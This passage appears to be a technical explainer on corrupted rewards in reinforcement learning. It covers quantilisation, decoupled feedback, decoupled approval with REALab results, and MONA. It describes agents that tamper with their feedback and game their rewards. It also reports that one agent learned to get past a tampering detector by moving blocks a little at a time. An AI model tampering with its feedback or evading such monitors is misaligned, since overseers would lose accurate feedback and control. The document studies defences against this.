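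Quantilisation is a more selective way of choosing at random. A quantiliser picks at random from the options that score well, whereas a maximiser takes the one that scores best. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, while an agent that searches hard for the most extreme option may end up choosing only among bad apples.

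In the version Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent first moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

The threshold δ involves a trade-off. Suppose there are N states and at most q of them are corrupt. Since high rewards are common, the proof takes the pool of states above the threshold to contain at least (1 − δ)N states. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most q/((1 − δ)N). In the worst case a corrupt state is worth 0, and every other state in the pool is worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

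δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N))

A higher threshold makes the honest states in the pool better, but it also makes the pool smaller and the corrupt states a larger share of it. The best balance is

δ = 1 − √(q/N)

which gives a time-averaged regret of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. For instance, if one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the pool contains at least 32 states, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%. Under Theorem 16, the RL and CR agents can have a regret close to 1 in environments as easy as this.

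The bound rises quickly as corruption becomes more common, from 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt to 0.53 if 10% are. With four states and two of them corrupt, it is 0.91, which is higher than the ¾ that the CR agent can lose. The quantiliser may do better than its bound. In the four-state example its threshold is 0.29, so it picks from B, C and D, and if A and D are corrupt its average regret is ½.

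Choosing at random helps here because the same corruption can't spoil every choice the agent might make. In the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states are exactly the ones a reward maximiser prefers. If corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing at random would bring no benefit.

Randomising over actions does not protect an agent as well as randomising over states. Everitt and colleagues describe a task with one uncorrupted state worth almost 1 and one corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. Only one action leads to the uncorrupted state, and all the others lead to the corrupt one. An agent that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser with a threshold of at most ½ picks at random between the two states, so it ends up in the uncorrupted one half the time.

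### The 2017 gridworld

Everitt and colleagues compared these methods on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows averages, with standard deviations for the quantilisers' true rewards.

| Agent | Observed reward, one goal tile | True reward, one goal tile | True reward, two goal tiles | True reward, four goal tiles |
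|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning went to the corrupt tile and stayed there, apart from its random exploration. Its true reward was 0.009, but its observed reward was 0.923, so someone who saw only the training log would have thought it was doing well. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates, also spent most of its time on the corrupt tile.

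The quantilisers usually did much better, but their results varied a lot between runs. A quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays on it and earns almost no true reward for the rest of the run.

The results for one goal tile are hard to reconcile with the definition of the agent. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds leave the same two tiles to choose from, the goal tile and the corrupt tile. An even choice between them should give an average true reward of about 0.45. The average for δ = 0.2 is not far from this, but the other two averages, 0.133 and 0.049, are much too low to be due to chance over 100 runs. With two and four goal tiles, an even choice should give 0.6 and 0.72, and the reported averages are reasonably close. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain why.

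The formula gives δ = 1 − √(1/25) = 0.8 for this grid, and its bound would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64. With one goal tile, the agent got 0.049. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that high rewards are common, because most of the grid's tiles are empty and worth 0.1. But the result shows that the formula can be a poor guide when good options are scarce.

### Costs and limits of quantilisation

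The simple quantiliser also relies on being able to stay in one state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general version that chooses between whole policies, which must collect their rewards in different states. Otherwise it might only be choosing between routes to the same corrupt state. They say this version is impractical because of the data and computation it would need.

A quantiliser gives up some observed reward even when nothing is corrupt, though the loss can be modest. In the boat race, going round in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser could choose from a wide range of winning policies by giving up about 20% of the score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment of methods that make an agent optimise less strongly. It argues that they significantly reduce performance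 by restricting the agent's planning everywhere, and that they are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify this loss.

A similar trade-off arises when a language model produces several answers and a reward model, a program trained to score answers, picks one. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares picking the highest-scoring answer with using a selection rule that satisfies differential privacy, a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. If the scoring errors follow a normal distribution, the error in the top answer's score grows without bound as the number of answers increases, while the error under the private rule approaches a finite limit. But the private rule's choice does not always beat an ordinary answer, even by the reward model's own scores.

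It also matters whether the score overestimates or underestimates performance. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies quantilisers that imitate the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. A quantiliser that imitates the top tenth takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, so if the score misses some harm, the expected harm is at most ten times theirs. Carey shows that quantilisation has the best guarantee when the score can overestimate performance but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. When the score can underestimate performance without limit but can't overestimate it by more than a fixed amount, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee.

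In Carey's experiments on three simulated control tasks and games, quantilisers beat agents that maximised the flawed score in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the guarantee applied.

The attendant's stops make the observed reward lower than the true reward. The aisle is worth 0.8, but its observed reward is 0, so a quantiliser with any threshold above 0 leaves it out of the pool. The robot may still find good work elsewhere, since the bound allows for a few corrupt states of either kind. But it will never choose the aisle, and it can't discover that the zeros were wrong by choosing at random among the other stations.

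## When does feedback about other states correct the reward estimate?

Under self-observation, the robot with four stations could not check its readings, because it saw each station's reward only while it was there. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem can disappear if the agent also learns about a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance if someone in the office tells the robot what work at D is worth.

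### Decoupled feedback

In a CRMDP with decoupled feedback, an agent in state s receives a pair instead of a single reward. The pair consists of a randomly picked state s′ and a reading R̂_s(s′) of that state's reward. The reading is blank, written #, if the agent can't observe the reward of s′ from s. An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which every reading about another state is blank.

An observation graph has an arrow from s to s′ whenever an agent in s can get a reading for s′. With ordinary rewards, each state's only arrow points back to itself. With decoupled feedback, arrows from several states can lead to s′, and we can call those states its vantage points.

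Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it gets a reading. A corrupt state can distort any reading the agent receives there, whichever state the reading is about, but it has no effect on readings received elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for sensor faults. A short circuit in the shower affects what the robot perceives there, even if the reading is about the kitchen. As before, designers may have made some states safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

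In this model the agent can't choose which state it gets feedback about. The Corrupt Feedback MDP of Kumar and colleagues lets the agent submit a query along with its action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses the Corrupt Feedback MDP to study feedback on actions.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. With decoupled feedback, it gets a reading for both states from each state, and the readings are the same each time: 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

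| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, ordinary feedback rules out only the last row and leaves three possibilities. Decoupled feedback leaves only the first row.

The two sets of readings happened to agree. If the agent had read 0 and 1 in state 1 but 1 and 1 in state 2, it could have inferred that one of the states was corrupt, but not which one.

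### When a majority is enough

Theorem 19 in the longer version of the paper gives conditions under which the agent learns the true reward whatever the readings turn out to be. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. For every state s′, at least one of these conditions must also hold:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

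Under these conditions, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time.

A reading from a safe state is always correct. If no reading comes from a safe state, at most q of the more than 2q readings are wrong, so more than q are correct. The correct readings all agree, because s′ has only one true reward. They therefore form a majority, and the agent can take their value as the true reward.

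When at most one state is corrupt (q = 1), three vantage points are enough to find a state's true reward. If the readings for the aisle are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the 0 must be wrong, because otherwise two states would be corrupt. With only two readings, 0.8 and 0, either could be wrong.

The same tie can occur in the four-station example, where up to two stations are corrupt. Suppose the robot can read the rewards of all four stations from each of them. At B and C it reads ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 for A to D, but at A and D it reads 1, ½, ¾ and ¼. Either A and D are corrupt and the best station is D, or B and C are corrupt and the best station is A. The robot has only 2q = 4 vantage points, one fewer than the theorem requires. One reading of each station's reward from a safe office would break the tie.

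The agent also needs a correct value for q. If its designers tell it that at most one state is corrupt, but two of three vantage points have the same fault, it will accept the wrong reward as certain.

Everitt and colleagues mention that the agent needs somewhat fewer observations if it identifies corrupt states as it goes and then ignores them. For example, if q = 1 and three readings for the aisle show that station A is corrupt, every other state must be reliable, so one reading from any of them is then enough.

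To collect the readings, the proof uses an agent that moves at random. The expected time is at most

4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, by the quickest route. For four stations that are one step apart, with one action leading to each, the bound is 4,096 steps, though a random walk would need only about 54 on average. For the 25-tile grid from the quantilisation experiment, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶. An agent that planned its route would be much faster, so the bound matters mainly because it is finite.

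### Why the average regret disappears

The CR agent is the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. With ordinary feedback it can do almost as badly as possible, but Theorem 20 shows that, under the conditions of Theorem 19, its time-averaged regret tends to zero in every CRMDP in the class.

The proof compares the CR agent with a simpler two-stage policy. This policy first explores at random until it has identified the true reward function, then runs UCRL2, an existing algorithm that learns how the environment responds to actions. UCRL2's total regret grows roughly as the square root of time, and the exploration stage adds a fixed expected amount, so the policy's regret per step shrinks to zero.

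The CR agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so its expected regret under that prior can't exceed the simpler policy's. Suppose the CR agent kept losing k reward per step in one CRMDP with prior weight b. Its expected regret after t steps would be at least about b · k · t, which would eventually exceed the simpler policy's. The CR agent therefore can't keep losing reward at a steady rate in any CRMDP to which it gives positive prior weight.

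The prior still affects how long the agent takes to do well, but it no longer decides where the agent ends up.

### Rewards, human actions, stories and reviews

Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to compare four sources of information about reward.

An ordinary reward signal meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state.

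In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent works alongside a person who knows the true reward and infers the reward from what the person does. If the person turns left at a junction, the places to the left are presumably worth at least as much as those to the right. The agent sees this choice only at the junction, and it learns only about places a few steps away. It therefore gets feedback about each place from only a few locations, often fewer than the theorem requires.

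Riedl and Harrison proposed that agents could learn human values from stories. A story can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear it almost anywhere, so the agent could learn about each state from many other states. In a corrupt state, the agent might hear only stories about its own greatness, but stories heard elsewhere would outweigh these.

In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. The agent can receive this evaluation in the laboratory, where its designers have made sure the channel works.

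| Source | States it informs about | Where the agent receives it | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The current state | In that state | Only without corruption |
| Observed human actions (CIRL) | States within a few steps | Near those states | Often not |
| Stories | Any state a story can describe | Almost anywhere | Plausibly, with more than 2q vantage points |
| Later human review | Any state the reviewer evaluates | A safe place | Plausibly, with a safe vantage point |

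The comparison assumes that an agent can turn a story into an accurate reward for a particular state, which may be harder than finding enough states in which to hear a story.

Everitt and colleagues expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest. They point out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

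In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) extend the idea from places to times. A person's comparison of two past events informs the agent only about the past, while a person's action also informs it about what might come next. A reward predictor, the part of an agent that learns what to reward, could also withhold a high reward from a situation that looks good until data from a trusted situation confirm that it is good. Everitt and Hutter caution that decoupled data alone may not be enough, because an agent might gain by feeding its reward predictor false data for long enough to change its predictions.

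### How observed actions can mislead a CIRL agent

Everitt and colleagues report that safety researchers disagreed about whether corrupted data could mislead a CIRL agent. Some argued that it could not, because the agent treats its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to falsify them. Others thought the agent was as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner. Theorem 19 suggests that the answer depends on the observation graph.

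Everitt and colleagues support this with an example that has two states, which we can picture as a loading dock and a storeroom. The robot can go to either one whenever it likes. It can also wait. If it waits at the dock, it stays there whatever the person does. If it waits in the storeroom, the person can push it towards the dock or hold it back. When the robot waits in the storeroom, its camera always shows the person holding it back, yet half the time it ends up at the dock. Two hypotheses explain this:

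- The person prefers the dock. The camera gives a false picture in the storeroom, where the person is really pushing the robot, and a push works half the time.
- The person prefers the storeroom. The camera works, and holding the robot back fails half the time.

Both hypotheses predict the same pictures and the same movements, so the robot can't learn which is true. If it started with odds of 4 to 1 that the camera works, it keeps those odds and stays in the storeroom. If the person prefers the dock, the robot makes the worst possible choice at every step.

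The observation graph shows why. The camera works at the dock, but the person can't influence anything there, so all of the robot's evidence about their preferences comes from the storeroom. If the robot could ask the person at the dock which room they prefer, that would solve the problem.

The example works only because the two hypotheses happen to predict that the robot moves equally often. If holding the robot back worked 70% of the time under the second hypothesis, the robot could tell the two apart by counting how often it moved. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is much more elaborate than the one for ordinary rewards, and that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable.

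### Where overrides fit

Overrides seem closest to the human actions in CIRL, though Everitt and colleagues do not include them in their comparison. If a person turns the robot back at the yard gate, the robot receives evidence there that going indoors is better than going into the yard. This evidence concerns places within a few steps of the gate.

Overrides are less informative than ordinary human actions in one respect, because they happen mostly when a person objects. A person who doesn't intervene may approve or may not be watching.

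Suppose the aisle has an entrance at each end. The robot could be overridden at either entrance or in the aisle itself, so it could get feedback about the aisle from three places. That would be enough to correct the reward estimate if at most one of the three were corrupt. But if the nervous attendant watches all three, the same nervousness affects all the feedback.

Reviewing the day's logs in the office would give better decoupled feedback. The robot in the earlier example gave a 0.7 probability to the hypothesis that the aisle was worth 0.8 and the stops hid this. It kept sorting for a reward of 0.6 because it expected only 0.56 in the aisle. If a reliable reviewer says the aisle is worth 0.8, the robot can go back to the aisle.

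Even an unreliable review can help. Suppose the reviewer approves of 90% of the shelving that is worth 0.8, but also of 20% of the shelving that is worth 0. After one approval, the probability that the aisle is worth 0.8 rises from 0.7 to

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

The robot then expects a reward of about 0.73 in the aisle, which is more than it gets for sorting. Further stops could never have changed which option it rated higher.

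The office is a safe place to judge from only if the records are accurate too. A reviewer in the office who watches video from a broken camera in the aisle still bases the judgement on an error from the aisle.

### Consistent misjudgement

Decoupling removes errors that depend on where the agent is. It doesn't remove an overseer's mistake about what a state is worth.

Suppose the attendant sincerely believes that shelving fragile goods is worth 0.3, but the designers value it at 0.8. The robot asks about it from ten places and gets 0.3 each time. If the robot assumes that at most one place is corrupt, it concludes that 0.3 is the true reward. With ordinary feedback, it could have remained unsure.

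Everitt and colleagues point out that their No Free Lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback. Without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way. They suggest that handling an irrational person or a mistaken evaluation probably requires assumptions other than a limit on the number of corrupt states. Quantilisation can still be used in these cases because it doesn't depend on the cause of the corruption, but it also needs corrupt states to be rare.

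A second reviewer who makes different mistakes could help by giving the robot reason to doubt the 0.3. The theorem does not cover this case directly, because it is stated in terms of the number of places rather than the number of people.

### Comparing neighbouring states

Mancuso and colleagues compare each state's observed reward with those of nearby states, so their method doesn't need to observe a state's reward from another state. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them, and one way to rank the states is to count their conflicts. In what they call a "spiky" CRMDP, the true rewards vary smoothly, and each corrupt state has more conflicts with uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state has in total.

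For example, suppose five aisles stand in a row, with a distance of 0.1 between neighbours. The table shows two sets of observed rewards, one where an attendant presses stop in the third aisle only and one where attendants press stop in the three middle aisles.

| | Aisle 1 | Aisle 2 | Aisle 3 | Aisle 4 | Aisle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward, stops in aisle 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
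| Number of conflicts | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Observed reward, stops in aisles 2 to 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Number of conflicts | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first case, the algorithm marks aisle 3 as corrupt and stops, because the remaining aisles no longer conflict. Aisles 2 and 4 are each worth 0.8 and are 0.1 away from aisle 3, so aisle 3's true reward must be between 0.7 and 0.9. The method uses 0.7, which is enough for the robot to prefer aisle 3 to sorting.

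In the second case, the algorithm makes the opposite mistake. It marks aisles 1 and 5 as corrupt because they have the most conflicts, and it accepts the three zeros. This CRMDP is not spiky, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but the robot can't tell this from the readings.

With this method, the agent never needs to revisit states or receive information from elsewhere, but someone has to supply a suitable distance. If the designers double all the rewards, they must double the distances too. Mancuso and colleagues also describe a version that checks one run of experience at a time, but it requires the condition on conflicts to hold within every run the agent might make.

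They suggest combining their method with decoupled feedback. The gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards of the corrupt states bounds the agent's regret, so an agent that can ask a supervisor only a few questions could ask about the states where an answer would lower this bound most. They did not test the idea.

### Random corruption and hidden rewards

Some recent work assumes that corruption occurs at random steps. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), a biased coin toss at each step determines whether an adversary can replace the reward with any value it chooses.

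Repeated visits help under this assumption. If an attendant presses stop on a random 30% of visits to the aisle, 100 visits give about 70 readings of 0.8 and 30 of 0. Their average is 0.56, so a robot that relied on it would go back to sorting. The median is 0.8, which is the true reward. If the attendant presses stop on every visit, the median is 0, so taking the median can't replace decoupled feedback when a fault is systematic.

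*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) makes the same assumption about the agent's observation of the next state, which is sometimes replaced with an arbitrary one. Everitt and colleagues had listed corrupted information about the current state as an open question, and this paper addresses the case where the corruption is random.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents that sometimes can't see their rewards. A monitor, such as a human supervisor, determines whether the agent sees the reward. If the supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same. In one example, an agent can reach gold bars by going up, a snake by going right, or either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest by going left. It can never observe what is on the left, so it assumes the worst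 and takes the gold.

This suggests that the software could log the reward for an overridden step as blank instead of 0, so that the robot would not mistake the attendant's stop for evidence that the aisle is worthless. But a robot that assumes the worst about unseen rewards would still avoid the aisle, so it would need a review or some other source of information about the aisle's value.

### Can language models use a second source?

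Theorem 20 is about a Bayesian agent, which by definition draws the right conclusion from decoupled feedback. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) used a two-button game to test whether language models also draw the right conclusion.

Exactly one button pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the payouts may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both. If the reports reverse, either the payouts could have swapped or the scorekeeper could have started lying, and further reports can't settle which. Nik Khah then gave the models one verified record of what a later round had paid. Once the scorekeeper starts lying, it lies on every round, so comparing the record with its report for that round settles the question.

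The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, identified a lying scorekeeper every time. But it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. For Llama-3.1-70B, these error rates were 26% and 48%. The 38% is the most reliable of the four figures, because in that situation Qwen always answered correctly when the prompt stated what had happened. Its errors there evidently came from failing to infer what had happened from the record, rather than from misunderstanding the question.

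Irrelevant details affected the models' verdicts on honest scorekeepers. The Qwen models did worse when the record concerned the sixth round instead of the fifth, and Llama did worse when a different letter stood for "honest". These 2024 models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that can reason first might do much better.

The models also often failed to act on a correct verdict. Nik Khah separately asked them which of two new buttons would give a reward, with only the same scorekeeper's reports as evidence. Even when the Qwen models had correctly identified the scorekeeper as a liar, they chose the button it reported as the winner more than 80% of the time.

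## Can feedback on an action be shielded from that action's effects?

A robot can check its reward reading for one place by asking about it from another. Moving elsewhere doesn't shield feedback on an action, because the action itself may change the feedback the robot receives for taking it. Suppose an attendant rates the warehouse robot's actions on a console with a dial. The attendant gives 1 for shelving a box and 0 for bumping the console, but a bump also turns the dial, which adds 5 to the rating entered on that step. The robot therefore receives 1 for shelving and 5 for bumping, so it learns to bump the console.

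Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues propose a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent samples one action to take and, independently, another to ask about. It learns only from the feedback on the action it asked about.

### Corrupt feedback MDPs

The method uses the Corrupt Feedback MDP of Kumar and colleagues. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k. The overseer's true feedback is δ(s, k). The action leads to a new state s′, and the agent observes

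d̃ = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where c is the corruption function. Because c depends on s′, the action can change the feedback. The environment determines c, while the designer chooses what kind of feedback δ provides, such as a reward, a demonstration or advice. The model keeps the true reward separate and uses it only to evaluate the agent.

In decoupled approval, each query names an action, and δ is the overseer's approval of it. The overseer already considers long-term consequences when rating an action, so the agent doesn't need to add up future ratings. It sets the discount factor to 0 and looks for the action with the highest expected approval in the current state.

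No method can learn from feedback that may be corrupted in any way at all, so Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to every answer:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c_s′

The amount c_s′ can depend on the action the agent took, but not on the action it asked about. The dial fits this assumption because a bump adds 5 to the attendant's rating, whichever action is being rated.

### Why the corruption cancels

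Suppose the robot shelves half the time and bumps half the time, and independently picks its questions in the same proportions. This gives four equally likely combinations of action and question.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve | Shelve | 1 |
| Shelve | Bump | 0 |
| Bump | Shelve | 6 |
| Bump | Bump | 5 |

Ratings average 3.5 for questions about shelving and 2.5 for questions about bumping. Both averages are 2.5 too high, so they still differ by 1, as the attendant's true ratings do. If the robot later bumps only 10% of the time, the averages fall to 1.5 and 0.5 but still differ by 1.

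The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, samples a and k independently from the current policy π_θ, where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. It then updates them by

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π_θ(k | s)

Here ∇ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction that makes action k more likely. An ordinary policy-gradient method uses the same rule, but the feedback is always about the action the agent takes, so k = a.

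To find the average effect of the corruption, we can put d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′ into the update. The expected value, leaving out α, is

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π_θ(k | s)] + E[c_s′ · ∇ log π_θ(k | s)]

The first term is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval. In the second, c_s′ depends on a but not on k, and the agent samples the two independently, so the expectation splits into a product:

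E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π_θ(k | s)]

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever the value of θ:

Σ π_θ(k | s) · ∇ log π_θ(k | s) = Σ ∇π_θ(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The corruption, however large, therefore drops out of the expected update. With coupled feedback, the product step fails because c_s′ depends on the same action that appears in the gradient.

Individual updates can still be wrong. When the robot bumps the console while asking about bumping, it receives a 5 and becomes more likely to bump. These errors average out over many steps, but larger corruptions add more noise, so the agent is likely to need more updates.

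The attendant only needs to see that bumping the console gets no boxes shelved, and doesn't have to know that a bump turns the dial. If the attendant rated both actions at 1, decoupled feedback would give the robot no reason to prefer either, because the method removes the reward for tampering but adds no penalty for it.

### Q-learning needs a correction

The Q-learning version, DA-QL, adjusts the estimate for the action the agent asked about, using the usual update rule with the observed rating as the target. Independent sampling is not enough here, because the policy changes during training and the estimates combine answers from different periods. Suppose the robot mostly bumps during half of its training and mostly shelves during the other half. In each period it picks its questions in the same proportions as its actions.

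| Average rating for questions about | Period with 90% bumping | Period with 10% bumping | Plain average over both | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Bumping | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Shelving gets the higher rating in each period, but bumping has the higher average when the periods are pooled. The robot asks about bumping mostly in the period when it also bumps a lot, so most of those answers include the extra 5. It asks about shelving mostly in the period when the dial is nearly always accurate. The bump has no direct effect on which question the robot asks, but the policy influences both whether the robot bumps and what it asks about.

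DA-QL corrects this by dividing the learning rate by the probability of asking the question:

α = α₀ / (M(s) · π_K(k | s))

where α₀ is a constant, M(s) counts visits to the state and π_K is the policy that picks the questions. An answer about shelving then counts nine times as much in the first period as in the second, which gives both periods equal weight. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval. The estimates themselves may remain too high or too low. DA-PG needs no extra correction, because the gradient of log π_θ(k | s) already includes a division by the probability of the question.

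The test environment had two actions, and the worse one added 10 to any feedback. Over 100 runs with random starting estimates, DA-QL favoured the better action on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without the correction and none with coupled Q-learning. The uncorrected version often worked if the agent started out unlikely to tamper, because the extra 10 then seldom appeared.

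### The REALab experiments

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. A pair of blocks, called a register, stores a number as the distance between them. The overseer's program writes a rating by moving one block, and the agent can change the rating by pushing or throwing either block. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

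In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The approval ratings came from a neural network that had first been trained with secure access to the true rewards. The network rated each action by its estimated value compared with the average action, and didn't penalise tampering.

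| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL, rewards through the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
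| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. DA-PG matched that rate. It tampered two thirds less than the agent trained with coupled approval, but its return was only 0.3 higher, which is within the variation between training runs. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering and raised the return. These figures come from only two training runs per agent, although each was evaluated over 5,000 episodes.

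Much of the reduction in tampering didn't require decoupling. Agents that learned from coupled approval tampered far less than standard RL agents, which optimized for the sum of future rewards. The approval-trained agents moved a register if they came across one while collecting apples, but they didn't go looking for one. A short-sighted agent has no reason to spend several steps reaching an opportunity to tamper unless the overseer also approves of those steps.

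The tampering detector fired in 98% of episodes when tested on a standard agent, but it failed once an agent trained against it. That agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling did not reduce tampering. Every approval agent, coupled or decoupled, tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard RL. The ratings came from a network trained to avoid tampering. Decoupling may add little when the overseer already recognises and disapproves of tampering.

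Uesato and colleagues also ran the policy-gradient agents in 1,000 small random environments with corruptions larger than the rewards. DA-PG earned more than 80% of the overseer's own true return in all of them, while the coupled version did so in 35%.

### When the assumptions fail

Corruption can depend on which action is being rated. Suppose bumping the console adds 5 only to ratings of bumping, perhaps because it jams the dial for that entry. If the robot bumps the console half the time, ratings of shelving average 1 and ratings of bumping average 2.5, so the robot learns to bump. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandising and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

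Decoupling may still help if the action is rare. If the robot bumps with probability p, the answers to questions about bumping average 5p, which is below 1 when p is under 20%. A robot that starts below that level will tend to bump less and less, while coupled feedback would give it a 5 for every bump. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee of this kind holds but haven't proved one.

Other corruptions violate the formula without changing which action the robot prefers. If a bump replaced any rating with 5, and the robot shelved and bumped equally often, shelving would average 3 and bumping 2.5. The gap would be half its true size, but shelving would still have the higher average. If the robot bumped on every step, all the ratings would be 5 and it would learn nothing from them.

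Some distortions in feedback are part of the rated behaviour itself. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines how training language models on human feedback can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand, when that behaviour tends to accompany good answers. Asking raters about an answer the model didn't give would not remove this error, because they would still prefer good answers that also promote the brand.

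The method also depends on an overseer who can judge long-term consequences, since decoupling doesn't correct the overseer's mistakes. Decoupling can even make those consequences harder to judge, because the overseer has to rate actions that the robot doesn't take and never sees their results.

Even an expert may misjudge an action by wrongly predicting how the robot will behave afterward. A narrow ledge could be the best route for a robot that never slips but a poor one for a robot that often does. Ideally, approval would reflect the robot's current skill and change as it improves, but Uesato and colleagues say people may find it unnatural to give feedback this way. Their experiments avoid most of these difficulties by using a program as the overseer. Training ran for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate individually.

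The method also requires short-sighted learning. When the robot asks about shelving but bumps the console, the next state results from the bump. The robot can't use that state to estimate the future value of shelving, so the overseer has to provide all the foresight.

The size of an action also matters. If the robot chooses between single movements, tampering might take dozens of steps, and short-sightedness alone could prevent it from learning the sequence. If it chooses between instructions such as "reorganise the aisle", one action could include moving the console, and decoupling would help most in cases like this.

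### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop a related method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which also uses short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

At each step, a MONA agent picks the action that maximises

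r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

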